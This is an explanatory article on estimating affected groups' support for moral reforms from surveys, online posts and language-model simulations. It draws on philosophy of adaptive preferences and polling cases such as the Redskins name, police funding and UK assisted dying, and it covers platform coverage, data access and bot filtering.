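# Estimating affected groups' stance on moral reforms with language models and text mining

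## Why a group's own stance matters and how it can be estimated

Many moral reforms aim to change or protect the lives of one group in particular. This is the *affected group*, as distinct from the people who campaign for or against the reform. A ban on marriage before eighteen mostly affects girls and young women in places where early marriage is common, and a minimum wage for domestic workers affects those workers. The group's *stance* is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral towards the reform.

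The question of what a group wants usually arises when someone, such as a legislator or a charity, has to decide whether to back a reform that affects it. Often no good survey exists. The group may be small or scattered, its members may distrust interviewers, or pollsters may have surveyed the general public and reached too few members to report their answers separately. Researchers then turn to what members write online, to archives, and to language models that answer survey questions as if they were members. They want to estimate *endorsement*, the share of a defined population that supports a stated reform, though people may dispute who belongs to that population.

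### The argument for consulting the people affected

One reason to estimate a group's stance on a reform is that it may be evidence about whether the reform is right. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson develops this argument in detail, using the abolition of slavery as the main case. Anderson starts from contractualism, the view that moral rules are rules everybody could accept together. On that view, finding out what people can accept is partly empirical work. In the podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), Anderson adds that philosophers are too unrepresentative of humanity to do this work by reflection alone.

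Power makes the difficulty worse, because people who can enforce their demands on others find it hard to tell what they want from what is right. Anderson's example is the French Enlightenment thinker Condorcet, who believed that the rights of both women and enslaved Africans were being violated. He demanded immediate equal rights for women but proposed a transition lasting decades for the enslaved. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet imagined that freed people would form mobs and take revenge, that the plantation economy would collapse, and that the former masters could meanwhile teach the enslaved to use freedom responsibly. Anderson attributes the difference to Condorcet's privilege and his isolation from the people he was writing about. Hostility to abolition cannot explain it, because he sincerely supported the cause.

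Slaveholders went further and wrote at length that enslaved people were content, and better off than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that enslaved people escaped north in a continuous stream, while no such stream of free workers went south to ask for enslavement. Enslaved people also broke tools and walked off plantations without passes, and Anderson counts every such act as a refusal to accept the regime. In a 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, which Tam quotes, Anderson argues that social movements correct bias partly by informing the powerful of how existing norms fail everyone else.

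Sympathetic outsiders also made mistakes. White abolitionists tended to see slavery as cruelty that called for pity and protection, and Black abolitionists had to insist on full political and legal rights. When freed people later refused to work long hours, many whites took this as a sign that they were unfit for freedom, although the freed people had their own farms to tend and families to be with. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) compares the labour systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In all three, freed people's participation produced more freedom than the arguments of many white abolitionists would have. Asking freed people only whether they supported "abolition" would have missed most of what they had to contribute, because the dispute was over what abolition should include.

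Tam accepts that power biases reasoning but disputes part of the history. Parliament outlawed the British slave trade in 1807 after a long campaign whose founders, petitioners and sugar boycotters were mostly white Britons. Enslaved people in the colonies took no equal or direct part in it; Tam calls it "at best a representation of slaves rather than a contention by slaves". Tam also thinks the campaign relied heavily on appeals to national honour to persuade people. If so, a just reform can succeed without the direct participation of the people it is for. This is a serious objection to Anderson's account of how moral change happens, but it does less damage to the narrower claim that matters for measurement, which is that people know things about their own condition that others get wrong.

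Anderson does not treat every movement as a source of moral knowledge. In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Anderson (2014) agrees that social movements are not progressive in themselves, in response to the remark that the National Rifle Association now uses the abolitionists' campaign methods. The size of a campaign is therefore a poor guide to what the affected group thinks. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging a moral change by the process that brought it about, which avoids assuming from the start that the present view is correct. An observer can investigate part of that process by finding out whether the people concerned had a say and what they said.

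### Adaptive preferences

The main counter-argument is that people may come to accept what harms them. Philosophers call the resulting attitudes *adaptive preferences*, a term from Jon Elster. His model is the fable of the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides it never wanted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster takes this to be an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, so it differs from changing one's mind through learning.

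Martha Nussbaum's best-known case is Vasanti, a woman in India whose husband abused her. Vasanti thought of the abuse as "painful and bad, but, still, a part of women's lot in life". A pollster who asked women in that position about a new domestic violence law might record indifference, but it would be strange to conclude that the law was unnecessary. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) accepts that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities contains many items that women in the past did not want for themselves. To limit paternalism, Nussbaum makes capability the political goal, so that people have the option but may decline to use it. It seems to follow that a group's opposition counts more against a reform that compels its members than against one that gives them a new option.

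Serene Khader worries that outsiders will apply the concept of adaptive preference too freely. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her definition in full in its review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. The preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing, it must have formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and there must be reason to believe that people might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Unlike Elster's account, this definition does not require the person to be irrational or unaware of what is happening.

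Khader also describes how observers misread reasonable people. They may take a choice between bad options for a considered preference, when it shows only how someone ranks the available options. They may overlook a trade-off, as when they infer that a woman who risks HIV infection to avoid angering her husband doesn't care about her health, when she may be protecting her income and physical safety. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. The reviewer finds these distinctions illuminating but doubts that Khader should keep the word "adaptive" for choices that are rational under bad conditions, since the fault then lies in the conditions.

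Philosophers disagree about how much authority adaptive preferences have. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports Uma Narayan's description of the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say openly that seclusion limits their education and mobility, but they also value the propriety and standing it brings. Marilyn Friedman argues that even a woman who stays with an abusive partner may have reflected critically and rejected the alternatives. Terlazzo objects that Nussbaum's approach respects people in one way but not in another. If campaigners may call any unwelcome answer adaptive, they also have no reason to ask a group for its view. Anyone who wants to discount a group's opposition as adaptive needs separate evidence, for example that members changed their minds after living under better conditions.

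Endorsement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reform to be right. A group may oppose something that would help it or support something that would harm it, and some beneficiaries of reform, such as infants and animals, cannot answer. Measuring a group's stance is still useful. It can refute factual claims made in the group's name, as the evidence of escapes refuted the slaveholders, reveal a split where campaigners describe a united community, and show which version of a reform the members prefer. Khader's first warning also applies to the wording of the question. It should let people compare the reform with their present situation, because their current behavior shows only how they rank the options they already have.

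### Stance and sentiment

Any such measurement must separate a person's position from their mood. Suppose a woman writes, "I married at fifteen and I still grieve for the school years I lost; let my daughter wait until she is grown." Her tone is sad, but her stance on a law raising the minimum marriage age to eighteen is favourable. A program that scored only emotion would label the sentence negative, and a careless analyst would then count her as an opponent of the law.

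*Sentiment* is the emotional tone of a text, positive or negative. Stance always has a target, and changing the target can reverse it. The same sentence would count as "against" if the target were the right of families to arrange marriages at any age. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) describes stance as evaluative alignment and sentiment as emotional tone. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide for political scientists, treats stance as the way a person would answer a proposition, so it corresponds naturally to a survey answer. In contrast to the marriage sentence, the guide's example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" is cheerful in tone but opposed to Trump.

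Researchers used sentiment as a substitute for stance for some years, but two studies give enough evidence to rule this out. For *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label more than 4,000 tweets for stance towards one of five targets, including the legalization of abortion and the feminist movement. People also labelled the sentiment of the same tweets, without being shown the target. Knowing the sentiment helped a program classify stance but was not enough on its own. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2019) used a new dataset on four topics and data from an earlier competition, and also found that sentiment and stance did not align closely. Both studies used social media posts, so they do not show how large the gap is in letters or testimony.

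Mohammad and colleagues caution that a tweet with no sign of support or opposition does not make its author neutral, since the author may hold a firm view and not have expressed it. They gave labellers separate options for "neutral" and "no clue", and fewer than 1% of the tweets expressed neutrality. An analyst who counts all the unclear texts as "neutral members" would greatly overstate how many members are undecided.

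### Sources of an estimate

Much of this work now uses language models. A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly adding a likely next piece to the text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A *prompt* is the text that a user gives the model to respond to. Depending on the prompt, the same model can label what a real person wrote or generate the answers of an imaginary person.

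Online text is the most plentiful source. Researchers collect posts and comments, try to identify which ones come from members of the group, and label each for stance. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about building data centres, gave the same prompt to several openly available language models and compared their labels with those of two human experts. Because the same experts wrote the labelling rules, the comparison shows how well a model reproduces their reading of a post, which may differ from what the poster meant. This method also misses people who never post, so if a reform mainly concerns people who are rarely online, even perfect labelling will describe the wrong population.

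Archives offer evidence about people who were never surveyed, including those who no longer can be. They hold speeches, petitions, letters and testimony, along with records of actions such as escapes. In 1838 Moses Roper, who had been enslaved in the United States, told an audience in Leicester that the slaveholders had been telling their story for 250 years and that it was now the slaves' turn. *It is time for the slaves to speak* describes Roper as the first African American to make an extensive speaking tour of Britain. A speech like this is strong evidence of one man's stance and of experiences that others shared. It can't show what percentage of enslaved people held the same view, because few of them ever got to speak in public and slaveholders left far more written records.

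Simulated respondents are the newest source. In *silicon sampling*, a researcher writes a prompt that describes a person, such as a 34-year-old live-in domestic worker with two children, and has the model answer a survey question as that person would. The researcher repeats this for many descriptions and treats the answers as a sample. A *digital twin* is a more detailed simulated respondent based on one real person's profile and earlier survey answers. Simulation is cheap and can produce thousands of answers about a reform that no pollster has asked about. But the answers come from patterns in the model's training text rather than new observations of the group. People outside the group may have written much of that text, and the answers vary in accuracy.

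All of these estimates need to be checked, usually against a *benchmark survey* of the group's real members. In a simple random sample, every member has the same chance of selection, so the likely error can be calculated from the number of respondents. If a share *p* of the group supports the reform and *n* members answer, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the estimate will fall within about three percentage points of the truth in 95 samples out of 100. There is no such guarantee with self-selected text, however much of it is collected. Suppose a fifth of a group is online and 70% of that fifth support a reform, against 40% of the rest. True endorsement is 46%, but collecting more posts from the online members would only bring the estimate closer to 70%.

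Surveys have errors too. Some people refuse to take part, question wording shifts answers, and a domestic worker may not speak freely while her employer is in the next room. Surveys also don't solve the problem of adaptive preferences, since a woman in Vasanti's position may give an interviewer the same resigned answer she would give anyone else. But a survey does record how real members, chosen by a known method, answer the question at issue. A small survey is often enough. With 200 randomly chosen members, the margin of error is about seven points, easily small enough to detect the 24-point error in the example above.

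## Defining the group, the reform and what counts as support

Researchers can use a benchmark survey to check an estimate made from posts or simulated answers only if both measure the same quantity. So before reading any text, they must decide who belongs to the group, what exactly the reform is, and whose answers count as the group's own. Surveys about a football team's name, police funding and assisted dying show that these decisions can change the result, sometimes from a majority to a minority.

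### Who belongs to the group

Native American activists campaigned for decades to make the Washington Redskins, a professional American football team, drop a name that many people consider a slur. The Washington Post (2016) polled Native American adults about the name. Between December 2015 and April 2016, interviewers called random phone numbers across the United States for a general survey, asked people their race, and asked the 504 who identified as Native American about the team. The main question was "do you find that name offensive, or doesn't it bother you?" Nine percent said it was offensive, 90% said it did not bother them, and 1% had no opinion. A national survey in 2004 found the same percentages.

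In 2020 the psychologists Stephanie Fryberg, Arianne Eason and colleagues published very different results. They surveyed more than 1,000 self-identified Native American adults online. According to ICT, a Native news outlet, the participants came from all 50 states and 148 tribes. They rated statements such as "When sports fans chant the tomahawk chop, it bothers me" on a scale from 1 to 7. WTOP's *Study* (2020) reports that overall 49% found the team's name offensive, 38% were not bothered by it, and 13% were undecided or indifferent.

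Opposition rose with involvement in Native life. University of Michigan's *Native American mascots, names, chants* (2020) reports that it was 67% among people who often took part in tribal or cultural practices. Fryberg told an interviewer in Washingtonian's *A New Study Contradicts a Washington Post Poll* (2020) that it was 40% among those who did so least. Among people who *strongly* identify as Native American, 57% took offence at the team, eight points more than in the full sample, but ICT reported the 57% as the figure for everyone surveyed.

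Critics of the 2016 poll focused on who was in it. In *WaPo's new Redsk\*ns survey*, Adrienne K. (2016), a citizen of the Cherokee Nation, objected that 56% of the respondents were not enrolled in any tribe. She argued that being Native is a matter of citizenship as well as race, and compared the poll to one of "American citizens" in which only 44% hold citizenship. The newspaper's pollster, Scott Clement, answered similar complaints in an email exchange that the journalist Jacqueline Keeler (2016) published. He said that self-identification is standard practice and that the Census Bureau uses it too. He added that enrolled and unenrolled respondents gave much the same answers about the name. In the Mountain states, where 67% of respondents were enrolled, only 8% found the name offensive.

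Clement's reply is convincing on enrolment. Fryberg and colleagues also relied on self-identification, and in their data people with tribal affiliations were only slightly more likely than the whole sample to object to the name (52% against 49%). Cultural involvement mattered far more, and the 2016 poll did not measure it. Keeler had a stronger point about age. Only 76 respondents were under 30, and over half were 50 or older. The pollsters weighted younger respondents more heavily to match the census, but those 76 people still had to represent all young Native adults. In the 2020 study, 60% of young people objected to the name.

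Fryberg also criticizes the telephone poll on the grounds that people tend to give strangers agreeable answers, that "offended" is a strong word to use about oneself aloud, and that earlier questions on more serious subjects could have made a team name seem trivial. Outsiders cannot check the last point because The Washington Post published its own questions in order, but not the rest of the general survey around them. When Washingtonian asked about the new study, the newspaper replied that its 2016 poll was still the most recent one based on a random national sample. This is a fair criticism of the later study, since people who choose to take an online survey about Native identity may care more about it than those who do not.

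Membership alone can't explain the difference between the two results, because even the least involved participants in 2020 were more than four times as likely to object as the average respondent in 2016. The studies also differed in recruitment, interview method, answer scale and date, so nobody can say how much each contributed. In a 2019 online survey of 500 self-identified Native Americans, reported by WUSA9, 68% were not offended, a result between the other two.

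### How the question describes the reform

The reform in dispute was a change of name, but the main questions were about offence. Someone can be unoffended by a name and still want it changed, or dislike it and think the campaign a waste of effort. After the 2016 poll, leaders of the Change the Mascot campaign readily accepted that many Native people were unbothered, but in *Washington Post conducts poll on Native views of racist mascot* (2016) they call this resilience and deny that it entitles the league to profit from a slur. King (2016) likewise argues in *On the Washington Post Redskins Poll* that readers who focused on offence missed the harm the name does. Answers within the poll also varied with the wording of the question. Only 9% called the team's name offensive, but 21% of those asked said that the word "Redskin" was disrespectful of Native Americans in general.

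Policing gives a cleaner comparison because one organisation asked several questions at the same time. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, "defund the police" became a common slogan. Some people who used it wanted to disband police departments, while others wanted to move part of police budgets to services such as mental health treatment. Between June 23 and July 6, 2020, Gallup asked its web panel about these proposals separately. Among Black Americans, 70% supported reducing police budgets and shifting the money to social programs, and 22% supported abolishing police departments.

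Gallup (2020) also asked how much time people wanted the police to spend in their area. Among Black Americans, 61% wanted the same amount as now, 20% wanted more and 19% wanted less. An analyst could accurately report either that seven in ten supported defunding the police or that eight in ten wanted at least as much policing. If the same people answered both questions, at least 51% held both views. The views are compatible, since a person may want officers to patrol the street and someone else to answer a mental health call.

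Naming the benefit in the question probably matters too. Fortune (2020) reported that only a quarter of Americans of all races wanted less spending on their local police when the Pew Research Center asked them. At about the same time, 47% of the general public supported a proposal in a Gallup survey to cut police budgets and fund social programs. Pew's respondents could choose to keep spending about the same, but Gallup's could not, so naming where the money would go explains only part of the difference.

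Balcarová, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Black Americans' Support for the Police*, tested whether the result on police presence depended on Black respondents' unstated assumptions, such as that crime would rise or that reforms would make officers behave better. They surveyed 1,100 people, 511 of them Black, and randomly assigned them to read that crime was rising or falling, with or without new reforms, or to read no scenario. Most Black respondents wanted to keep or increase patrols and spending even when they read that crime was falling and no reforms were coming. Dolan (2024), in *Black Americans show robust support for maintaining or increasing police presence*, gives the shares as 85% for at least the current patrols and 87% for at least the current funding. Balcarová warned against taking this as opposition to reform, since most Black Americans also want more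 accountability.

Support for the budget proposal also changed over time, falling from 70% of Black adults to half by spring 2022, according to Gallup's *Americans Remain Steadfast on Policing Reform Needs in 2022* (2022). An analyst who pooled posts from 2020 to 2022 would get an average that might describe neither year. Gallup's *Racial Divide on Policing Narrows 5 Years After Floyd Death* has a more recent figure, but it measures confidence in the local police, which 64% of Black adults had in 2024, and doesn't show what they think of the police budget.

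The choices of group and wording also interact. If the people most affected by policing are those whom officers have treated badly, the 19% who wanted less police time is the wrong figure. Gallup found that 45% of Black Americans who reported disrespectful treatment in the previous year wanted less police time, which is still a minority.

### Spokespeople and members

Organisations that represent a group often state its position in public, but their members or the wider group may disagree. The dispute over assisted dying in the United Kingdom is an example. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have allowed terminally ill adults in England and Wales to end their lives with medication they took themselves. It fell in April 2026 after running out of time in the House of Lords (The Tablet, *Public do not support reviving assisted dying bill, poll finds*, 2026).

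Many disability organisations opposed the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill. Disability Rights UK was neutral until its trustees reviewed their position. Hadi, in *Say No To Assisted Dying*, attributes the change to the COVID-19 pandemic, in which disabled people accounted for almost 60% of deaths, and to years of underfunded social care. A coalition including Disability Wales, Inclusion Scotland and Disabled People Against Cuts also campaigned on the bill. Its members are listed in the UK DDPO Monitoring Coalition's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2025).

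Polls of disabled people have had different results. In an older poll of 1,036 disabled people, which PoliticsHome published on behalf of disabled campaigners for legalisation, 79% supported assisted dying for terminally ill, mentally competent adults within strict safeguards. Asked what disability rights groups should do, only 8% wanted them to oppose legalisation, while 36% wanted them to support it and 46% wanted them to stay neutral. So at least 43% of the sample supported legalisation but did not say that disability groups should support it. Surveys therefore need separate questions on whether people agree with a reform and whether they consent to an organisation advocating for it.

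In another poll, commissioned by the charity Scope around 2014, 64% of disabled people were concerned about a change in the law, according to PoliticsHome's *New research*. Each campaign had published the question that suited it, and this result is compatible with the 79% because people can be concerned about a change without opposing it. In a King's College London survey of the general public, 53% of those who wanted the current Parliament to legalise assisted dying also said they would worry about people being pressured into it.

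The organisations' case against the bill also limits what these polls can establish. Pollsters who ask about a law with strict safeguards are asking people to assume that the safeguards work. The UK DDPO Monitoring Coalition (2025) disputes that assumption, and criticised the government's equality assessment for taking the safeguards at face value despite the doubts of the Royal College of Psychiatrists and domestic abuse organisations. A disabled person who shares those doubts could honestly answer yes to the pollster and still want Parliament to reject the bill.

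There is also a dispute about who belongs to the affected group. The bill applied only to people who were terminally ill, but Disability Rights UK's *Why the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) bill does affect Disabled people* (2025) argues that terminally ill disabled people might ask to die because they are poor or lack adequate support. If so, the people most at risk are those who depend on failing services, and a poll of disabled people in general could easily hide their answers. A survey can avoid this by reporting those answers separately. Substituting the position of disability organisations would assume what the survey is meant to find out.

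In March 2026 Care Not Killing, a campaign group that opposes legalisation, reported a poll in which disabled people rejected private-sector involvement in assisted dying by 13 to 1 (Care Not Killing's *British public overwhelmingly rejects "forced participation" and "private profiteering"* (2026)). The result measures opinion on one feature of the service, so it is weaker evidence about support for legalisation than the headline suggests. Someone who wants the National Health Service to provide assisted dying would give the same answer as someone who wants nobody to provide it.

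Text needs the same caution, because campaigners write much of what appears online about a reform, so a count of posts may reflect the views of spokespeople rather than members. Personal networks and petitions have the same weakness. Keeler wrote in The Nation's *On the Shameful and Skewed 'Redskins' Poll* that she has 50 first cousins enrolled in two Native nations and that none of them like the Redskins name, and Adrienne K. pointed to a petition with 5,892 Native signatures. Both are good evidence that many Native people objected, but neither shows what percentage did. Some campaigners object to using percentages at all. The Diné activist Amanda Blackhorse told ICT that polls have no place in human rights issues, and that the people who matter are those whom mascots have harmed. Her argument is about what should decide the question, and a researcher can report it alongside an estimate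 of endorsement.

### Principle, bill and priority

A person can support a reform in principle but oppose every actual proposal for it. In January 2026 YouGov (2026) found that 20% of British adults supported assisted dying in principle but opposed it in practice, because they did not think adequate laws were possible. They would count as supporters in a survey that asked about the principle, but might count as opponents in one that asked about legislation.

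Measuring support for a specific bill depends on telling people what it contains. In March 2026, Ipsos' *Assisted dying polling* (2026) described the terms of the assisted dying bill to UK adults aged 18 to 75, and nearly two thirds wanted it to become law. Two months later, after the bill had fallen, Whitestone Insight asked 10,222 people whether they would want their MP to support a law that went through without full scrutiny in both Houses. A majority in every constituency said no, and The Tablet reported this as a refusal to revive the bill. But the question was about how a law is passed, and many of those who said no may have supported the bill itself.

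Supporting a reform is also different from treating it as a priority. In the same Whitestone poll, majorities everywhere wanted Parliament to fix the health service and improve palliative care before considering assisted dying. In the 2016 team-name poll, only 20% of Native respondents called the issue personally important, and 54% said it was not at all important. Giving a reform low priority does not mean opposing it, but it may be a reason for a charity to spend its money on something else.

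### Why "no opinion" needs its own category

In the 2016 poll, 24% of respondents had heard nothing about the debate over the team's name, and another 32% had heard not too much. Only 1% were recorded as having "no opinion" on the main question, and the rest chose one of its two answers. Both people who like the name and people who have never thought about it could choose "doesn't bother you", so the 90% who did can't be counted as support for keeping the name.

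Researchers need to distinguish between people who have considered a reform and are neutral, people who have no view, and people who refuse to answer. Merging these categories hides whether more information might change the result. Dropping them is worse, because the result then measures support only among members who support or oppose the reform, rather than across the whole group. For example, if 45% of a group support a reform, 30% oppose it and 25% have no opinion, leaving out those with no opinion raises measured support from 45% to 60%.

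### A worked specification

Suppose legislators in Maravel, an invented city, propose a bill to end live-in domestic work. Supporters say live-in workers are never off duty. Some workers reply that they could not afford a room of their own. Before collecting any data, a researcher who wants to know what most of these workers think could write the following.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | Everyone aged 18 or over who, on 1 March 2027, does paid housework or care in a private home in Maravel and sleeps there at least four nights a week, with or without a work permit |
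| Target sentence | "From January 2028, employers in Maravel should have to stop housing domestic workers in their own homes and pay them a housing allowance of 300 crowns a month instead." |
| Answer options | Strongly support, somewhat support, neither, somewhat oppose, strongly oppose, no opinion; refusals recorded separately |
| Date range | 1 March to 31 May 2027, after the bill's publication and before the vote |
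| Endorsement | The two "support" answers as a share of everyone who answers, including "neither" and "no opinion" |
| Result against majority endorsement | The whole 95% range around the estimate lies below 50% |

The population excludes union officials who no longer do the work, and the researcher reports their position separately. The researcher also reports former live-in workers separately, because they have tried both arrangements and can help show whether current workers have merely adapted to theirs. The target sentence includes the allowance because the bill does. A second question covers the ban without the allowance, to test whether support depends on the money. Further questions cover the principle, the bill's importance compared with higher wages or a weekly day off, and whether respondents want the union to speak for them. A 2025 post about sleeping on a kitchen floor is useful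 background, but it doesn't count as a position on the bill, which did not yet exist.

Suppose that 400 randomly chosen workers answer, and 44% support the bill, 31% oppose it, 10% choose "neither" and 15% have no opinion. The 95% range for support runs from about 39% to 49%, so the result is evidence against the claim that most live-in workers want the bill, although supporters outnumber opponents. If the researcher had not set the rule beforehand, a campaigner could have dropped the workers who chose "neither" or had no opinion and announced that 59% of live-in workers were in favour.

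## Collecting text that the group itself wrote online

After fixing the population and the target sentence, a researcher needs to find text that members of the group wrote themselves. Each choice about where and how to search excludes some of them. A researcher who collects only Reddit posts will miss a worker who only talks on WhatsApp, and a keyword search for the bill will miss a worker who complains about her hours but never names it. These exclusions cause *coverage error*, the error that arises when some members of the group have no chance of appearing in the data.

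### Choosing platforms

Platforms differ a great deal in who uses them. In the first half of 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults which ones they ever use. Some of the results, in percentages, were:

| Platform | All adults | Aged 65 or over | Income under $30,000 | High school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84 | 65 | 77 | 77 |
| Facebook | 70 | 59 | 69 | 67 |
| Instagram | 51 | 21 | 42 | 42 |
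| TikTok | 37 | 11 | 44 | 43 |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| Reddit | 25 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 18 | 7 | 14 | 14 |

Many studies of online opinion use X or Reddit, where most posts are public and easy to search. Reddit is a poor place to look for low-paid workers, because only 12% of Americans with a high school education or less use it, compared with 36% of college graduates. TikTok is more popular with the less educated group (43%) than with college graduates (28%), but much of what people say there is spoken in videos, which researchers must first transcribe. WhatsApp reaches 56% of Hispanic adults and 24% of white adults, but its conversations are mostly private, so researchers need the participants' consent to read them.

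In addition, many platform users do not post. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reports in *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles* (2026) that 49% of adult social media users now post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Since 89% of adult internet users are on at least one platform, this means about 44% of them post, share or comment. The share who write about a particular reform is far smaller. Diaz, Gamon and colleagues estimate in *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey* (2016) that only a small fraction of one percent of people online discuss any given topic on a given day.

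### Getting access to posts

Researchers used to get much of this data for free. Twitter gave academics an *API*, which let their programs request posts in bulk, and Meta ran CrowdTangle, a tool for analysing public posts on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), Twitter announced the end of free academic access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms with at least 45 million EU users. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes one route to public posts and another by which vetted researchers can request non-public data, such as moderation records. Both routes are for studying "systemic risk in the EU", according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. Whether research on a group's view of a reform qualifies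 depends on how broadly regulators read that phrase, and a study of domestic workers in Nairobi would not obviously qualify because they are outside the EU.

Platforms have not always complied. The European Commission found that X had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews of applications, imposed tight quotas and blocked *scraping*, the automatic collection of posts from public web pages. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan to fix these problems. The decision also confirmed that platforms may not use prices to restrict research or contracts to ban scraping.

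TikTok and Meta grant access, but on terms that make close reading difficult. Democracy Reporting International (2025) reports that TikTok makes civil society researchers work in a "clean room", where the company checks every script and lets them export only aggregated results. Meta's Content Library API also limits exports to aggregates. These restrictions make it hard to have members of the group read the posts or another team check the labels.

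Posts may also be missing from these tools without the researcher knowing. Tech Policy Press' *What X's corrected action under the DSA fixes on data access* describes a study that ran test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. The researchers recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to those accounts, then requested the same posts through the official research tools. The tools returned only some of the posts and left out some of the information attached to them. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) concludes that such filtering gives researchers a structurally biased picture.

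### Choosing search terms

Campaigners on both sides tend to use a bill's official name and hashtags, but an ordinary member of the affected group may write only about being woken at midnight to warm a bottle. A search for the bill would miss her post, as well as posts that mix languages or spell the key words differently.

Roberto Cerina and Raymond Duch, who use language models to poll American voters from their posts on X, have worked out partial remedies. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) describes a protocol that Cerina ran five times during the 2024 presidential campaign. He searched for all the candidates in a single query, because separate searches would have collected too many supporters of minor candidates. Collecting 1,000 posts with a slogan for a reform and 1,000 with a slogan against it would be a similar mistake, because the split would come out close to even whatever the group thought.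 To reach people who rarely discuss politics, Cerina gave equal weight to searches on randomly chosen trending topics. A researcher studying domestic workers could likewise search for posts about rent and days off, then look for those users' views on the bill.

An early comparison shows how much the topic affects who posts. *Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion* (Mitchell and Hitlin, 2013) compared tweets about eight events with national polls and found that the two matched for only two events. When a federal court ruled against California's ban on same-sex marriage in 2012, 46% of the Twitter reaction was positive and 8% negative. Among poll respondents who had heard of the ruling, 33% were pleased and 44% were disappointed or angry. But reaction to President Obama's State of the Union address that year was more negative on Twitter (21% positive, 40% negative)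 than in the poll (42% positive, 27% negative).

The exact gaps matter little now, because only 13% of American adults used Twitter at the time and the software scored tone rather than stance. But the error changed direction from topic to topic, which Mitchell and Hitlin attribute partly to different people joining in, so a researcher can't measure the bias on one reform and subtract it from the next. Diaz and colleagues, who had every tweet from the 2012 election period, found that the mix of participants also changed by the day and even by the hour, especially around major events. Posts from the day a bill is published may therefore come from a different mix of people than posts from the week before.

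### Identifying authors as members

The most direct evidence that an author belongs to the group is a self-description, such as "live-in nanny" in a profile. These statements are often reliable, although anyone can write "speaking as a nanny" to win an argument. The larger problem is that this method misses members who don't mention their work. Those who fear dismissal or deportation have good reason to hide it, and they may also see the reform differently. Quoting members who do describe themselves puts their privacy at risk, because an employer who searches for a quoted sentence may find its author.

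Researchers can use posts in a community, such as a forum for domestic workers, to find group members. This can reach workers who never describe themselves as such, but it also includes former workers, employers and recruiters. Moderators may delete one side's posts, and members who disagree with the prevailing view may leave. People in a support group usually expect only other members to read what they write, and may object to a researcher reading it even if the forum is open to anyone.

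A language model can also guess membership from names, photographs and posts. This covers many more accounts, but the errors can be very large. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) compared guesses by OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo with those of human raters. The two agreed more often than not on every characteristic except education. Even so, replacing a human rater with the model would put about 590 more people in a sample of 1,000 into the top income bracket, above $100,000. Nobody knew the users' real incomes, so the human raters may have made some of the errors. But a study of low-paid workers that relied on the model's guesses could discard most of the group.

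Guessing who belongs to the group is especially risky when the model uses opinions as clues to identity. If it uses opposition to early marriage as a sign that a woman married young, it will leave out women who married young and defend the practice, and the researcher will find a consensus that the model created. Guessing also poses the greatest privacy risk, because it produces a list of people who may be undocumented or gay and who never chose to disclose it.

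In a linked survey, the researcher asks people whether they belong to the group, rather than guessing, and requests permission to read their posts. Some researchers have done this with tweets. Members give their consent, but the researcher must then protect a file that links their names to their opinions. People who refuse are left out, and they are probably more cautious than those who agree. Cerina recommends this kind of matching to measure how often a model misjudges individuals.

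### Removing bots and organised campaigns

PoSSUM uses a language model to classify each account as a real person or some other entity, and discards organisations and bots. A filter like this can also discard real people, because a frightened member of the group who uses an invented name and no photograph may look very much like a bot.

Cerina and Duch consider bots a manageable problem for election polls. They cite estimates that bots made up 9% to 15% of active Twitter users before it became X, which is similar to the share of bogus respondents in online surveys. They also note that coordinated networks of fake accounts usually number only dozens or hundreds. Networks of that size matter little in an electorate of many millions, but they could distort estimates for a small group. If 1,000 real live-in workers have written about a bill, 200 fake ones would make up a sixth of the accounts.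 Cerina and Duch worry more about the growing volume of AI-written posts that readers can't easily tell from human ones.

Polls of this kind also give people a reason to manipulate the results. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (Cerina and Roumeas, 2025) discusses the objection that malicious actors could bias them to influence voters. Campaigners would have a similar motive if legislators treated posts as evidence of what a group wants.

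Real people who take part in an organised campaign need different treatment. A union may give its members a paragraph to paste into their posts, and a worker who pastes it probably agrees with it. Deleting every duplicate would remove members who find writing difficult. It is better to confirm that each author is a member, count each one once, and report the estimate with and without the copied text. The union uses its own account to speak for its members, so those posts belong in a separate count.

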